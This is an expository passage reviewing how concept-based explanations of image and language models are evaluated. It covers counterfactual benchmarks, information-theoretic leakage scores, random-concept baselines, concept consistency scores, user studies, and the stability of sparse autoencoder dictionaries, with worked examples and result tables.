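Researchers cannot remove the wheels from an ImageNet photograph and leave everything else unchanged, so they build datasets in which they control the concepts. FunnyBirds, which Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth introduced in 2023, contains synthetic images of birds assembled from parts. A researcher can render a bird without its beak, run the classifier on both versions and compare the change in the logit with the importance an explanation gives the beak. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues cite FunnyBirds as an example of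 controlled evaluation, but they tested FaCT's deletions only on ImageNet.

Changing the input measures a different effect from changing an activation. Removing the beak from an image should lower the "beak" activation, but it may also lower "head" and "bird", and all of these changes affect the logit. Setting only the "beak" activation to zero leaves the others unchanged. A method could predict one effect accurately and the other badly, so a benchmark has to specify which edit's effect a score should predict.

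CEBaB, a 2022 collection of restaurant reviews, was an early benchmark for text. People rewrote each review to change one aspect, such as the food or the service, and researchers compared a model's outputs on the two versions. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) points out that such human-written edits are expensive and only imperfectly approximate the true effect. A writer who changes the opinion of the food may also change the tone or length of the review.

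LIBERTy replaces the human writers with a structural causal model, a set of explicit rules for how the concepts in a text depend on one another and on chance. Suppose the texts are job applications and education influences work experience under the rules. To create a counterfactual, the benchmark changes the applicant's education, keeps the chance factors fixed and recalculates everything that depends on education. A language model then writes the new application from the altered concepts. The reference effect is the difference between the tested model's outputs on the two applications.

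This effect includes the change in work experience, so it will differ from the score of a method that changes education and holds experience constant. The rules determine which concepts change, but the language model that writes the text may introduce other differences, which would make the reference less accurate.

Toker and colleagues evaluated a wide range of explanation methods on five models and found that the methods had substantial room for improvement. They also found that proprietary language models were much less sensitive to demographic concepts such as gender, and they attribute this to measures taken after pretraining. A good explanation of such a model should give these concepts low scores, even if a reader expects them to matter.

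*Walk the Talk?* (2025) applies the same idea to the explanations that language models write for their own answers. An auxiliary language model rewrites each question to change a concept's value or remove the concept, and the researchers estimate how much each concept affects the answers. To get stable estimates from limited data, they assume that similar concepts have effects of similar size throughout a dataset, although the direction can vary between questions. They measure faithfulness as the correlation between these estimated effects and how often the model's explanations claim that each concept had an influence. A model can therefore score well by mentioning influential concepts more often than unimportant ones, even if it describes the size of their effects incorrectly.

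## Testing whether a named concept carries only what its name says

A concept's score can predict the effect of every edit and still mislead, because the activation may carry information beyond what the concept's name describes. Suppose a classifier must distinguish two equally common bird species that both have yellow bellies. The "yellow belly" activation is 0.91 for every bird of the first species and 0.97 for every bird of the second. Both values correctly indicate a yellow belly, so the concept is 100% accurate. But a label predictor with a weight of 100 and a bias of −94 turns them into logits of −3 and 3 and identifies every bird, so the explanation attributes the difference between the species to a feature they share.

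Correcting the concept also makes the model less accurate. When a user confirms the yellow belly by setting the activation to 1, the logit rises to 6 for every bird. The model then assigns them all to the second species, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

### Measuring leakage in bits

Information theory gives leakage a precise definition. The entropy H(Y) measures the uncertainty about Y, and for two equally likely species it is one bit. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

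I(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

The true label for "yellow belly" is "yes" for both species, so it provides 0 bits about the species. The activation provides one full bit. With C for a true concept label and Ĉ for the activation, Espinosa Zarlenga defines two kinds of leakage:

task leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

inter-concept leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)

If only the second species has a hooked beak, the "yellow belly" activation also leaks one bit about "hooked beak". The comparison with the true labels matters because many concepts are related. For example, an activation for "black" should carry some information about "dark colour".

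Researchers noticed the problem soon after concept bottlenecks returned to use. In 2021, Margeloiu and colleagues examined which parts of the input influenced concept encoders, and found that an encoder can predict a concept accurately without relying only on that concept's features. The same year, Mahinpei and colleagues showed that label predictors can use the extra information in continuous activations. Rounding the activations to 0 or 1 would remove the leak in the bird example. However, *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) notes that Mahinpei and colleagues still found leakage with rounded activations, though it was weaker. An encoder could, for example, wrongly output "no yellow belly" for every bird of the second species, which would leak the full bit but make the concept predictions less accurate.

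Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) state the general objection in their title, *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*. The concept loss trains an activation to contain its concept but doesn't penalise anything else the activation contains. Even a narrow layer with one number per concept can carry extra information, because a single real number can distinguish any number of species.

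### Two scores that can disagree

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) shows how leakage changes the activations. In its synthetic task, the answer is "yes" if at least one of two concepts is present. With independent training, the first concept's activations mostly cluster near 0 and 1, as they should. With joint training and a concept-loss weight λ of 1, they also vary with the second concept and the answer. With λ at 0.01, they resemble the answer more than the concept. This may be why the jointly trained knee model with the same λ got worse when Koh and colleagues corrected its concepts.

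Parisini and colleagues turn the definitions into scores:

task leakage score = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)) / H(y)

inter-concept leakage score = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)) / √(H(ĉᵢ) × H(ĉⱼ))

"Yellow belly" has a task leakage score of 1, the maximum. The paper reports that the scores strongly predict how models respond to corrections, better than earlier measures do. It traces leakage to four causes: too little weight on the concept loss, an incomplete concept list, an unsuitable label predictor, and concept representations that can carry too much information, such as the vectors in concept embedding models.

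The scores compare only the amount of information, not its content, so an activation that loses half a bit of genuine information about the task and gains half a bit of leaked information has a task leakage score of zero.

Makonnen and colleagues instead measure what the activations add once all the true concepts are known:

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Makonnen and colleagues estimate the two terms by training two classifiers, one on the true concepts alone and one on the true concepts plus the activations, and comparing their average losses. In the bird example, the classifier without the activation can only guess, so its loss is one bit. The classifier with the activation has zero loss, so the leakage is one bit. Overconfidence distorts these losses, so they recalibrate the classifiers before comparing them.

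Most tests of the measure used synthetic data, where the leakage could be controlled. The estimates fell as the true leakage fell in nearly all configurations, most reliably when the classifiers were boosted decision trees. A few estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity.

Parisini and colleagues' synthetic task shows how the two approaches can give different results. If the two concepts are independent and each is present half the time, the first concept's label provides 0.31 of the answer's 0.81 bits. If that concept's activation encodes the whole answer, its task leakage score is 0.62. By Makonnen and colleagues' conditional measure, the leakage is zero, because the two true concepts already determine the answer. Checking whether an activation matches its own name requires the per-concept score, because the conditional measure detects only information that the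 whole list of concepts lacks.

### Checking where the information comes from

Neither measure detects an encoder that predicts a concept correctly from the wrong evidence. For example, the labels in Koh and colleagues' bird data allow an encoder to predict "black wings" from a crow's beak. Such an encoder can match its labels exactly and leak nothing.

A locality test can catch this. The researcher edits the image outside the wings and checks that the "black wings" activation stays the same, then edits the wings and checks that it changes. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2025), Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that concept activations may depend on parts of the image outside the concept's location. The test needs concepts with a known location, so it suits "black wings" better than "medium-sized". The edited images must also meet the validity condition,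 since an encoder may react to a crudely covered beak only because it has never seen one.

### Random concepts that classify well

High task accuracy is weak evidence that concepts match their names. Schmalwasser and colleagues show this with post-hoc bottlenecks whose concepts are random directions drawn from a normal distribution, training only the linear label predictor. On CIFAR-100, accuracy approached that of the network without a bottleneck as the number of random directions grew. Bottlenecks with real concept names were only marginally more accurate than bottlenecks with the same number of random directions.

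A small example shows why. Let the original network's activation vector be (a₁, a₂) = (3, 1) and its logit 2a₁ + a₂ = 7. Two arbitrary mixtures serve as concepts:

r₁ = a₁ + 2a₂ = 5

r₂ = a₁ − a₂ = 2

The original logit equals r₁ + r₂ for every input, so a label predictor with weights of 1 and 1 reproduces the network perfectly. The logit also splits exactly into contributions of 5 and 2 from two meaningless concepts.

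Schmalwasser and colleagues give a general construction for the case where the activations occupy only m dimensions of a larger space. Each activation vector is then a = Uz, where the columns of U are m directions at right angles and z holds m coordinates. A random matrix P with at least m rows produces the concept activations c = Pa = PUz. With probability 1, the columns of PU are linearly independent, so its pseudoinverse (PU)† recovers the coordinates:

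z = (PU)† c

If W is the original final layer, then

logits = W a = W U (PU)† c

The right-hand side is a fixed matrix times c, which an ordinary linear label predictor can learn. If the concept layer also applies a reversible function such as tanh, the predictor has to undo that function first.

Real activations are more likely to lie near a curved surface than in a flat subspace. For smooth surfaces, Schmalwasser and colleagues cite a version of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, by which projecting onto enough random directions nearly preserves distances. The number of directions needed grows in proportion to the surface's dimension, but only logarithmically with the dimension of the surrounding space. With that many directions, a sufficiently flexible label predictor could approximately recover the activations.

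A post-hoc bottleneck's accuracy needs to be compared with that of a random baseline that has the same number of concepts and the same limit on weights. Recovering the activations from random directions usually requires many weights per class, so the limit that Srivastava and colleagues place on effective concepts makes those directions less useful.

### Borrowed images and machine-made labels

Since accuracy can't show whether concepts match their names, Schmalwasser and colleagues examine the concept activations directly. They call a concept layer faithful if it predicts the true concept labels as well as possible on images from the actual task. In Madsen and colleagues' terms, this is a test of interpretation.

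In the synthetic dataset Elements, the task is to classify a single object by its shape, colour and texture. Because the true concepts are known, the learned label predictor can be replaced with the correct rule from concepts to classes. If the activations represent the concepts they are named after, this rule should classify the objects correctly.

| Source of concept training | Concept accuracy on the task | Accuracy with learned predictor | Accuracy with correct rule |
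|---|---|---|---|
| Images from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Visually unrelated images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from DINOv3, an image model | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

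The learned predictor hides every failure because it can assign whatever weights make the misnamed activations useful. Concept accuracy is also a poor guide. Grounding DINO often missed the shapes and textures in these artificial images, but each image lacks most concepts, so an encoder that marks nearly every concept as absent still scores well. Conversely, the concepts with 70% accuracy had almost exactly the right directions. Their threshold for "present" was probably off, which did little harm to the rule.

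The first four rows test concepts learned from borrowed images. Schmalwasser and colleagues adapt a bound from the theory of transferring models between datasets:

error on the task ≤ error on the borrowed images + ½ × divergence + other terms

The other terms account for sample size and the error of the concept layer that does best on both sets combined. To estimate the divergence, they train a classifier to tell borrowed images from task images by their activations. If it misclassifies a share ε of the images, the divergence is about 2(1 − 2ε). This is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 1.6 if its error is 10%. A divergence of 1.6 raises the limit on the concept error by 0.8. Since the concept error cannot exceed 1, the bound then guarantees almost nothing.

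The divergence is more useful for comparing candidate datasets. On Elements, it correlated with the measured change in concept error at above 0.9, though across only four image sets. It also requires no concept labels for the task's images.

The last four rows concern incorrect labels on the right images. For a linear concept layer with a standard loss, the gradient is the average of (prediction − label) × activation. Training on machine-made labels c̃ stops when this average is zero. At that point, the gradient for the true labels c* is proportional to

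average of (c̃ − c*) × activation

If this is zero as well, training on the true labels would have produced the same concept layer. That happens if the labels are correct or if their errors are uncorrelated with the activations. A labelling model that outputs "boat" for every image containing water fails this condition, because the network's activations also respond to water.

Random flips don't meet the condition exactly, since they can only lower the label of a present concept and raise the label of an absent one. With 25% of labels flipped, the average label is 0.75 for present concepts and 0.25 for absent ones. The activations move towards 0.5 but stay on the correct side of it, which fits the 98% in the table.

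Schmalwasser and colleagues propose reporting both the size of the label errors and their correlation with the activations. When they ranked the labelling models by correlation alone, Grounding DINO came out best with the lowest correlation (0.142), followed by CLIP (0.152) and DINOv3 (0.155). But it was by far the worst with the correct rule, so correlation alone should not be used to choose a labeller. Both measures also need some true concept labels, which users of these methods usually lack.

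Misnaming a concept and leaking extra information through it are separate problems. Concept layers learned from the task's own images had no concept error, but the learned predictor still used extra information, according to one leakage score.

### Reducing leakage and what it costs

Independent training keeps the label predictor from learning to use leaked information, at the price of accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete. Moreau and colleagues try to keep the accuracy of joint training in f-CBM, their bottleneck for images and text, by adding the task leakage score to the loss:

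leakage loss = [(I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)) / H(y)]²

Computing mutual information usually involves sorting activations into bins, which leaves no useful gradient. The method instead uses smooth density estimates, placing a small bell curve on each activation and comparing the density within a class to the density overall. Squaring the difference also penalises activations that contain too little information about the task. The loss's weight starts at zero and increases during training, so that the concepts can form first.

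They also replace the linear label predictor with the one described earlier, which has one curve per concept and class. A linear predictor may cause the encoder to distort activations that a curve could use as they are. On news articles with photographs, switching to curves lowered the task leakage score from 0.208 to 0.145 and halved the concept error. The leakage loss lowered the score from 0.279 to 0.075 and reduced accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. It also reduced inter-concept leakage, which it doesn't target.

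| Data and CLIP version | Accuracy without bottleneck | Accuracy, independent | Accuracy, f-CBM | Task leakage, independent | Task leakage, f-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, small | 90.6% | 86.6% | 90.6% | 0.028 | 0.005 |
| News with photographs, small | 98.5% | 97.3% | 97.7% | 0.027 | 0.005 |
| 15 bird species, small | 91.3% | 66.2% | 79.3% | 0.032 | 0.026 |
| 15 bird species, large | 95.8% | 72.3% | 85.3% | 0.025 | 0.045 |

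On the news data, f-CBM leaks very little and loses almost no accuracy. On the birds, it remains 10 to 12 points behind the model without a bottleneck, and with the larger CLIP it leaks more than the independently trained model. It also detects the concepts less accurately than the independently trained model in all four rows.

Moreau and colleagues show the effect of the loss on the concept "athletic performance". Early in training, the concept's activation differed between articles about food, music and technology, although athletic performance should not distinguish these topics. Later in training, the three distributions of activations almost completely overlapped.

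f-CBM was also the only model they tested on the news data whose accuracy kept rising as they corrected more concepts. The independent model improved at first, then levelled off and got slightly worse, so low leakage doesn't guarantee that every correction helps.

The low scores call for some caution because Moreau and colleagues evaluate f-CBM with nearly the same quantity they train it to reduce. The loss is computed one concept at a time, so combinations of activations could still carry extra information. On the news data, the "true" concepts are similarity scores from other models. If those scores are systematically wrong, an activation can reproduce the errors perfectly and show no leakage.

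### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake when the list of concepts is incomplete. The input X then contains information about the answer Y that the concepts C lack, so I(Y; X | C) is above zero, and a model that passes on only the concepts cannot use that information. In the bird example, a pure "yellow belly" concept does not give the model enough information to determine the answer.

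The proposal is to let the missing information through without letting corrections destroy it. Suppose each concept's representation has a named part C̄ᵢ, which users can correct, and a remainder Rᵢ. Leakage is benign, according to Espinosa Zarlenga, if two conditions hold:

sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

localisation: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

Here R is the set of all remainders, and the subscript −i means every concept except i. Sufficiency requires the remainders to contain what the concepts miss. Localisation requires the named part to add as much information about the answer as the true concept would. A model of the two bird species would meet both conditions if "yellow belly" were 1 for every bird and a separate number identified the species. Setting "yellow belly" to 1 would then leave the model's answers unchanged.

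To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss:

intervention loss = task loss after setting every concept to its true value

The original bird model has a high intervention loss, because setting the activation to 1 erases the species. If the network has room elsewhere, it can lower the loss by storing the species there. More generally, the lowest possible value of this loss is

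H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

The network can't change H(Y | C), so minimising the loss maximises the information in the remainders, which is sufficiency. The derivation assumes localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that localisation arises because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and reading a concept from where users correct it is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere. This is still a hypothesis, but one experiment supports it. A network trained without a concept loss learned to respond to corrections of chosen neurons, and those neurons came to predict the concepts with an average AUC of 81%.

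The main experiment uses bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 concepts. A model with 22 named activations and 500 free ones, trained with the intervention loss, reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck. Both detected the concepts about equally well (AUCs of 93.7% and 93.9%). With only some of its concepts corrected, the model with free activations was more accurate than the independent bottleneck with all 22 corrected. Some leaky models trained without the intervention loss gained nothing from corrections.

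Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights for each species. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same in the two models, close to the 4.5 shared by two independent models with different random starts. Without the intervention loss, the overlap was 2.0. The overlap of 4.3 is good evidence that the leaky model gives the named concepts a similar role, but it doesn't measure how much of each logit they supply. Five hundred small weights can add up to more than five large ones, and the gain of nearly 26 points in accuracy suggests that the free activations determine many predictions.

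### Corrections that do harm along the way

Users rarely correct every concept. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo et al., 2026) studies what happens when users correct only some. It defines a set of corrections as harmful if it raises the average task loss compared with making no corrections.

They prove that correcting concepts can do harm even when leakage is benign, as defined above. For any level of harm, they can construct a case where localisation holds exactly, sufficiency holds as closely as desired, and correcting the concepts does at least that much harm. This can happen because the label predictor may have adapted to the encoder's mistakes. Suppose an encoder misses yellow bellies in shaded photographs of canaries, and a free activation registers the shade. The predictor learns that "shade without yellow" means "canary".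 Someone who corrects "yellow belly" creates a combination that the predictor associates with another species, so the corrected concept produces a wrong answer. The theorem is a worst-case result, and the harm can grow without limit partly because they measure it as squared error on unbounded outputs.

Verghese and colleagues drew 80 different sets of 50 concepts for the bird data, trained three models with free activations on each set, and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. Correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss by 0.0198 without the intervention loss and lowered it by 0.0019 with it. Even with the intervention loss, 91.2% of the orders passed through a harmful state.

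Their remedy penalises any single correction that increases the loss. If S is the set of concepts already corrected and i is the next one, the additional training term is

monotonic loss = average of max(0, task loss with S and i corrected − task loss with S corrected)

Training samples S and i at random and blocks this term from changing the concept predictions, so the rest of the network has to adapt to the corrections. With both losses, the average largest increase along the way fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004, and the share of orders with a harmful state fell to 51.4%. Accuracy stayed near 78% in all three models. The named concepts became somewhat less accurate, with a squared error of 0.146 compared with 0.141 for the model without either loss.

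More than half of the orders therefore still contain a harmful state, although the remaining harm is small. The harm was greater when the chosen concepts left more of the task unexplained, and some of it may come from unfamiliar combinations of concepts rather than from leakage.

### What the disagreement is about

Results so far show that leakage can make corrections backfire but doesn't always, and that training makes a large difference. Neither a low leakage score nor the intervention loss can replace testing the model with the kinds of partial corrections users will make.

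Whether a leaky model is interpretable depends on the definition. Parisini and colleagues require that a person can trace the output to the activations of meaningful concepts. A model with 500 free activations fails that standard, however well it responds to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga uses the field's common measures of task accuracy, concept accuracy and response to corrections, and the same model beats the independent one on these. He adds that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a strict bottleneck with an incomplete list of concepts predicts worse without explaining more.

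*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) takes a middle position, arguing that leakage about the task can be useful if the designer controls it, but that leakage between concepts is always undesirable. Where the leaked information is stored also matters to someone reading an explanation. If it is stored in the "yellow belly" activation, the name is wrong and the reader can't tell. Storing it in separate activations keeps the name accurate, and the leaked information then counts towards the residual.

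## Testing whether a learned concept is consistent and recognisable

FaCT learns its concepts without labels, so there are no labels to check their activations against. The images that activate a concept most might all show wheels, or they might show a mix of wheels, plates, clock faces and a few things nobody can name. The concept's contribution to the logit is exact in both cases, but it is only informative if the concept consistently responds to the same kind of thing and people can recognise it.

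### Scoring concepts against annotated parts

One way to measure consistency is to compare a concept with object parts that people have outlined by hand. Huang, Xue and colleagues proposed this for part-prototype networks in 2023. The researcher keeps the strongest pixels of the concept's heat map and compares this region with the outlined part:

IoU = area inside both regions / area inside at least one of them

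IoU, short for "intersection over union", is 1 if the regions coincide and 0 if they don't overlap.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues show how this fails on PartImageNet, a set of ImageNet photographs with outlined parts. One of their concepts responds to ship masts, which the annotators didn't outline, so it would count as inconsistent even if it detected every mast. Concepts for grass, helmets and floral dresses have the same problem. Another concept responds to the blaze on a dog's face, which is a small piece of an annotated part. If the blaze fills a tenth of the outlined head, a perfect map of it has an IoU of 0.1. The annotations also cover few classes and define parts separately for each, so they don't suit concepts that many classes share.

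### The C²-score

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues replace the annotations with features from DINOv2, an image model that tends to give similar vectors to corresponding parts of different objects. DINOv2's output is coarse, so they use a second model, LoftUp, to produce one vector per pixel. LoftUp's vectors were too similar to one another, so that a point on a broom resembled pixels in unrelated photographs. Subtracting the dataset's average vector largely removed this similarity.

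To score a concept, they first scale its map on each image so that the pixel values sum to 1. They then average the DINOv2 vectors using the map as weights:

summary of image I = sum over pixels of (map value × DINOv2 vector)

If the map marks only a wheel, the summary describes the wheel and ignores the rest of the bus. Next, they compare the summaries of all pairs of different images:

consistency = sum over pairs (I, J) of Sᵢ × Sⱼ × cos(summary of I, summary of J)

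Here Sᵢ is image I's share of the concept's total activation, so pairs of strongly activating images count most. Each pair enters the sum twice, once in each order. Suppose a concept has shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on three images, and the cosines are 0.8 for the first and second, 0.7 for the first and third, and 0.6 for the second and third. Its consistency is 2 × (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.10 × 0.7 + 0.06 × 0.6) = 0.45. The final score is

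C²-score = average consistency of the concepts − consistency of a random concept

The calculation uses only the 5% of activating images with the strongest activations, or ten images if that is more. A concept can therefore score well if its top images all show helmets, even if its weaker activations, which also contribute to the logits, come from a mixture of images.

### Why the random concept matters

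The random concept has an arbitrary map on every image. Its consistency is 0.0005 over images from all ImageNet classes, but averages 0.40 within a single class, because images of the same class, such as school buses, look alike in almost every region. CRAFT extracts concepts separately for each class, so each concept is only evaluated on images of that class. Without the subtraction, even a meaningless CRAFT concept would score about 0.40.

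The subtraction doesn't make the comparison entirely fair. A class-specific concept can score at most about 0.60, whereas a shared concept can come close to 1. The score is also too lenient on some entries in FaCT's shared dictionary, which respond almost exclusively to one class but have only 0.0005 subtracted. An entry that activated on a single class and highlighted arbitrary pixels would still score about 0.40. A stricter baseline would use random maps on the same images and with the same activation shares as the concept being tested.

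### Scores for FaCT and earlier methods

The table compares FaCT's concepts with B-cos channels, which are the individual coordinates of the same layer without an autoencoder.

| Network and images | Block | B-cos channels | FaCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 4 of 4 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | 3 of 4 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| ResNet-34, 200 bird species | 3 of 4 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
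| ResNet-34, 200 bird species | 4 of 4 | 0.32 | 0.58 |

FaCT's concepts are clearly more consistent than single channels by this measure. Some of the gain could come from dictionary entries that specialise in one class, for the reason above.

In the last block of ResNet-50, FaCT also scored higher than CRAFT and a channel-based method built on the work of Achtibat and colleagues, though these results appear only in a chart. Both earlier methods ran on conventional networks and used their own maps. CRAFT made its maps by enlarging the coarse activation grid, which mixes some background into each summary. The scores therefore depend on both the concept and its map, and a good concept with a blurred map can score below a worse one with a sharp map.

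The score also depends on how DINOv2 measures similarity. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues leave open how well DINOv2 handles different kinds of concept and whether another model would do better.

### Asking people

They also ran a user study with 38 volunteers. They drew 100 concepts at random from an early layer of a DenseNet-121 version of FaCT and 100 from a late one, plus 30 B-cos channels from each layer. For each concept, participants saw the ten images with the highest activation, along with a map of the pixels responsible for the activation, and rated from 1 to 5 how interpretable and consistent the concept was.

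The researchers prepared a second version of each of the 200 FaCT concepts, without the maps, which brought the total to 460 questions. They divided the questions among ten groups, so each question received about four ratings. No participant saw both versions of the same concept.

Participants rated FaCT's concepts much higher than the channels at both depths. The maps raised the ratings, particularly in the early layer, where the average gain was about half a point. The largest gains were for simple patterns that are hard to spot in a whole photograph. A concept for upward-facing curves gained 2.5 points, and one for backgrounds gained 3.

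The chart of this comparison includes only concepts that averaged 2.5 or less without the maps. Each concept had only about four ratings, so some of those averages were probably low by chance and would have risen with new raters even without the maps. The study therefore gives better evidence that FaCT's concepts beat channels than of exactly how much the maps help.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues then computed the Spearman correlation between the C²-score and each participant's ratings. This correlation is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. On late-layer concepts, it was positive for all 38 participants, above 0.4 for 33 and above 0.7 for 20. They don't report it for early layers, where the concepts are harder to recognise and an automatic score would be most useful.

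A high rating means a participant felt able to interpret the concept. Participants didn't have to write down what the concept was, so two people could both give it a 5 and disagree about its meaning. They also didn't have to predict which new images would activate the concept, or which class the network would choose. The CRAFT experiments with foxes showed that recognisable concepts can make people's predictions worse.

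### Automatic names

A dictionary with 16,384 concepts has too many to name by hand, so Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used CLIP-Dissect to name them. It compares how strongly a concept responds to each image in a collection with how strongly CLIP associates the same image with each word in a list. The concept gets the word whose pattern across the images is most similar to its own.

This method finds words associated with a concept, but they may not name the concept itself. Photographs of rugby contain many sports shirts, which would explain why the method named the person in a sports shirt "rugby" in the basketball example. The method can also only choose words from its list, which may have no word for an upward-facing curve.

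Renaming the concept "rugby" to "sports shirt" does not change its exact contribution to the basketball logit, but it changes what a reader concludes. "Rugby" suggests that the network confused two sports, while "sports shirt" suggests that it detected clothing common to both.

Researchers often test the description of a language model's concept by using it to predict which passages activate the concept. One model writes the description from the passages that activate the concept most, and a second model uses it to guess which other passages do. The share of correct guesses is the concept's automated interpretability score. This test catches descriptions that have little to do with the concept, but a description that is too broad can pass. If a concept responds only to volleyball and its description is "sport", the second model will accept every volleyball passage and wrongly accept only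 a few random ones.

### Whether another run finds the same concepts

If the dictionary reflects how the network represents images, training it again should give roughly the same concepts. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, measure this by pairing each direction in one dictionary with a direction in the other so that the pairs are as similar as possible overall:

stability = average cosine between paired directions

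They trained dictionaries of 2,000 concepts on DINOv2's activations, changing only the random seed between four runs.

| Method | Stability | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Convex NMF | 0.933 | 55.5% |
| Semi-NMF | 0.925 | 67.4% |
| SAE with a sparsity penalty | 0.710 | 83.9% |
| TopK SAE | 0.542 | 89.5% |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.927 | 89.3% |

TopK, the kind of autoencoder used in FaCT, reconstructed the activations well but was unstable. Fel, Lubana and colleagues took an average stability score near 0.5 to mean that about half the concepts reappear in a new training run and the rest are replaced. The average can't confirm this, because it would also be 0.5 if every concept's direction had turned by 60 degrees. In one of their examples, though, the second most important concept for "rabbit" had no close counterpart in another run. For language models, Paulo and Belrose found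 that only about 30% of features were shared between runs. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise concludes that an autoencoder's functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features.

The archetypal SAE in the last row builds each direction as a weighted average of 32,000 cluster centres, which represent the real activations. The relaxed version allows a small deviation from this average. This made the dictionary far more stable and barely worsened reconstruction. Some of the stability may come from the initialisation, because the published pseudocode initialises each dictionary at the cluster centres in a fixed order.

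A high stability score also doesn't show that the concepts are meaningful, since a procedure that always returned the same arbitrary dictionary would score 1. Fel, Lubana and colleagues therefore tested the methods on collages of four objects, checking whether a single concept could detect each object. On DINOv2's activations, the relaxed archetypal SAE averaged 94% accuracy and TopK 81%. The 81% is weak because each dataset had between 9 and 20 objects, and with 20 objects and four per collage, always answering "absent" is right 80% of the time.

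For FaCT, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues report stabilities of 0.76 in the second block of DenseNet-121 and 0.70 in the last. They call these comparable to the published results, but their runs used different values of k, the number of concepts active per position, and they don't report whether the seeds differed too. Runs that started from the same random dictionary would tend to agree more than runs with different seeds. So although the figures show that many concepts persist when k changes, they can't be compared directly with the 0.542 for TopK above.

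### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ask whether the usual measures can tell a learned dictionary from a partly random one. They trained autoencoders with 73,728 entries on the activations of the language model Gemma-2-2B, then trained three restricted versions:

- Frozen decoder: the dictionary directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
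- Soft-frozen decoder: each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start.
- Frozen encoder: the random directions that determine when each concept activates stay fixed, and the activation thresholds and the dictionary learn.

The table gives results for BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that applies the limit on active concepts to a whole batch. Probing measures how well the single best concept detects a property such as sentiment. Editing measures whether changing concept activations can, for example, make the model output that Paris is in Japan while still outputting that its people speak French.

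| Version | Variance explained | Interpretability | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.90 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.88 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues' claim that their baselines match trained autoencoders holds only for the best baseline on some measures. No single baseline matches the trained version on all of them. Across three layers in two language models, the trained autoencoders were significantly better at reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. With only three seeds per version, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two versions are equal.

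The soft-frozen decoder is only partly random, because training can still turn its directions towards features. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point has a free component of length 0.6, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions are nearly at right angles to any given feature, so training can use the free component to reach a cosine of about 0.6 with that feature. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a minimum cosine of 0.95, which leaves a free component of only 0.31. The variance explained fell to 0.691, while the probing score fell only to 0.637 and the editing score to 0.681. The probing and editing scores therefore respond, but only weakly, to how much the dictionary has learned.

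Chanin (2026) offers a partial reply in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, which tested several standard measures on artificial activations with known features. Probing accuracy generally rose with the quality of the dictionary but levelled off early. When the probe could use 16 concepts to detect a single feature, nearly every trained autoencoder scored above 0.99, although the average cosine between their directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Two dictionaries can therefore have similar probing scores even if one recovered the features considerably better. This supports the criticism of the measures, but it also means a tie with a random baseline doesn't prove that training achieved nothing. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of evaluation, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

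### When the network computes with the dictionary

These experiments used autoencoders that only observe a finished model. Madsen and colleagues object that a sparse feature in such an autoencoder may reconstruct an activation without being a causal unit in the computation. FaCT's concepts do take part in computing the logit, but the entries of a frozen random dictionary would too, and their contributions would still sum exactly to the logit. The random-baseline result therefore doesn't affect the exactness of FaCT's sums, but it does bear on whether FaCT's dictionary found features that the B-cos network already had.

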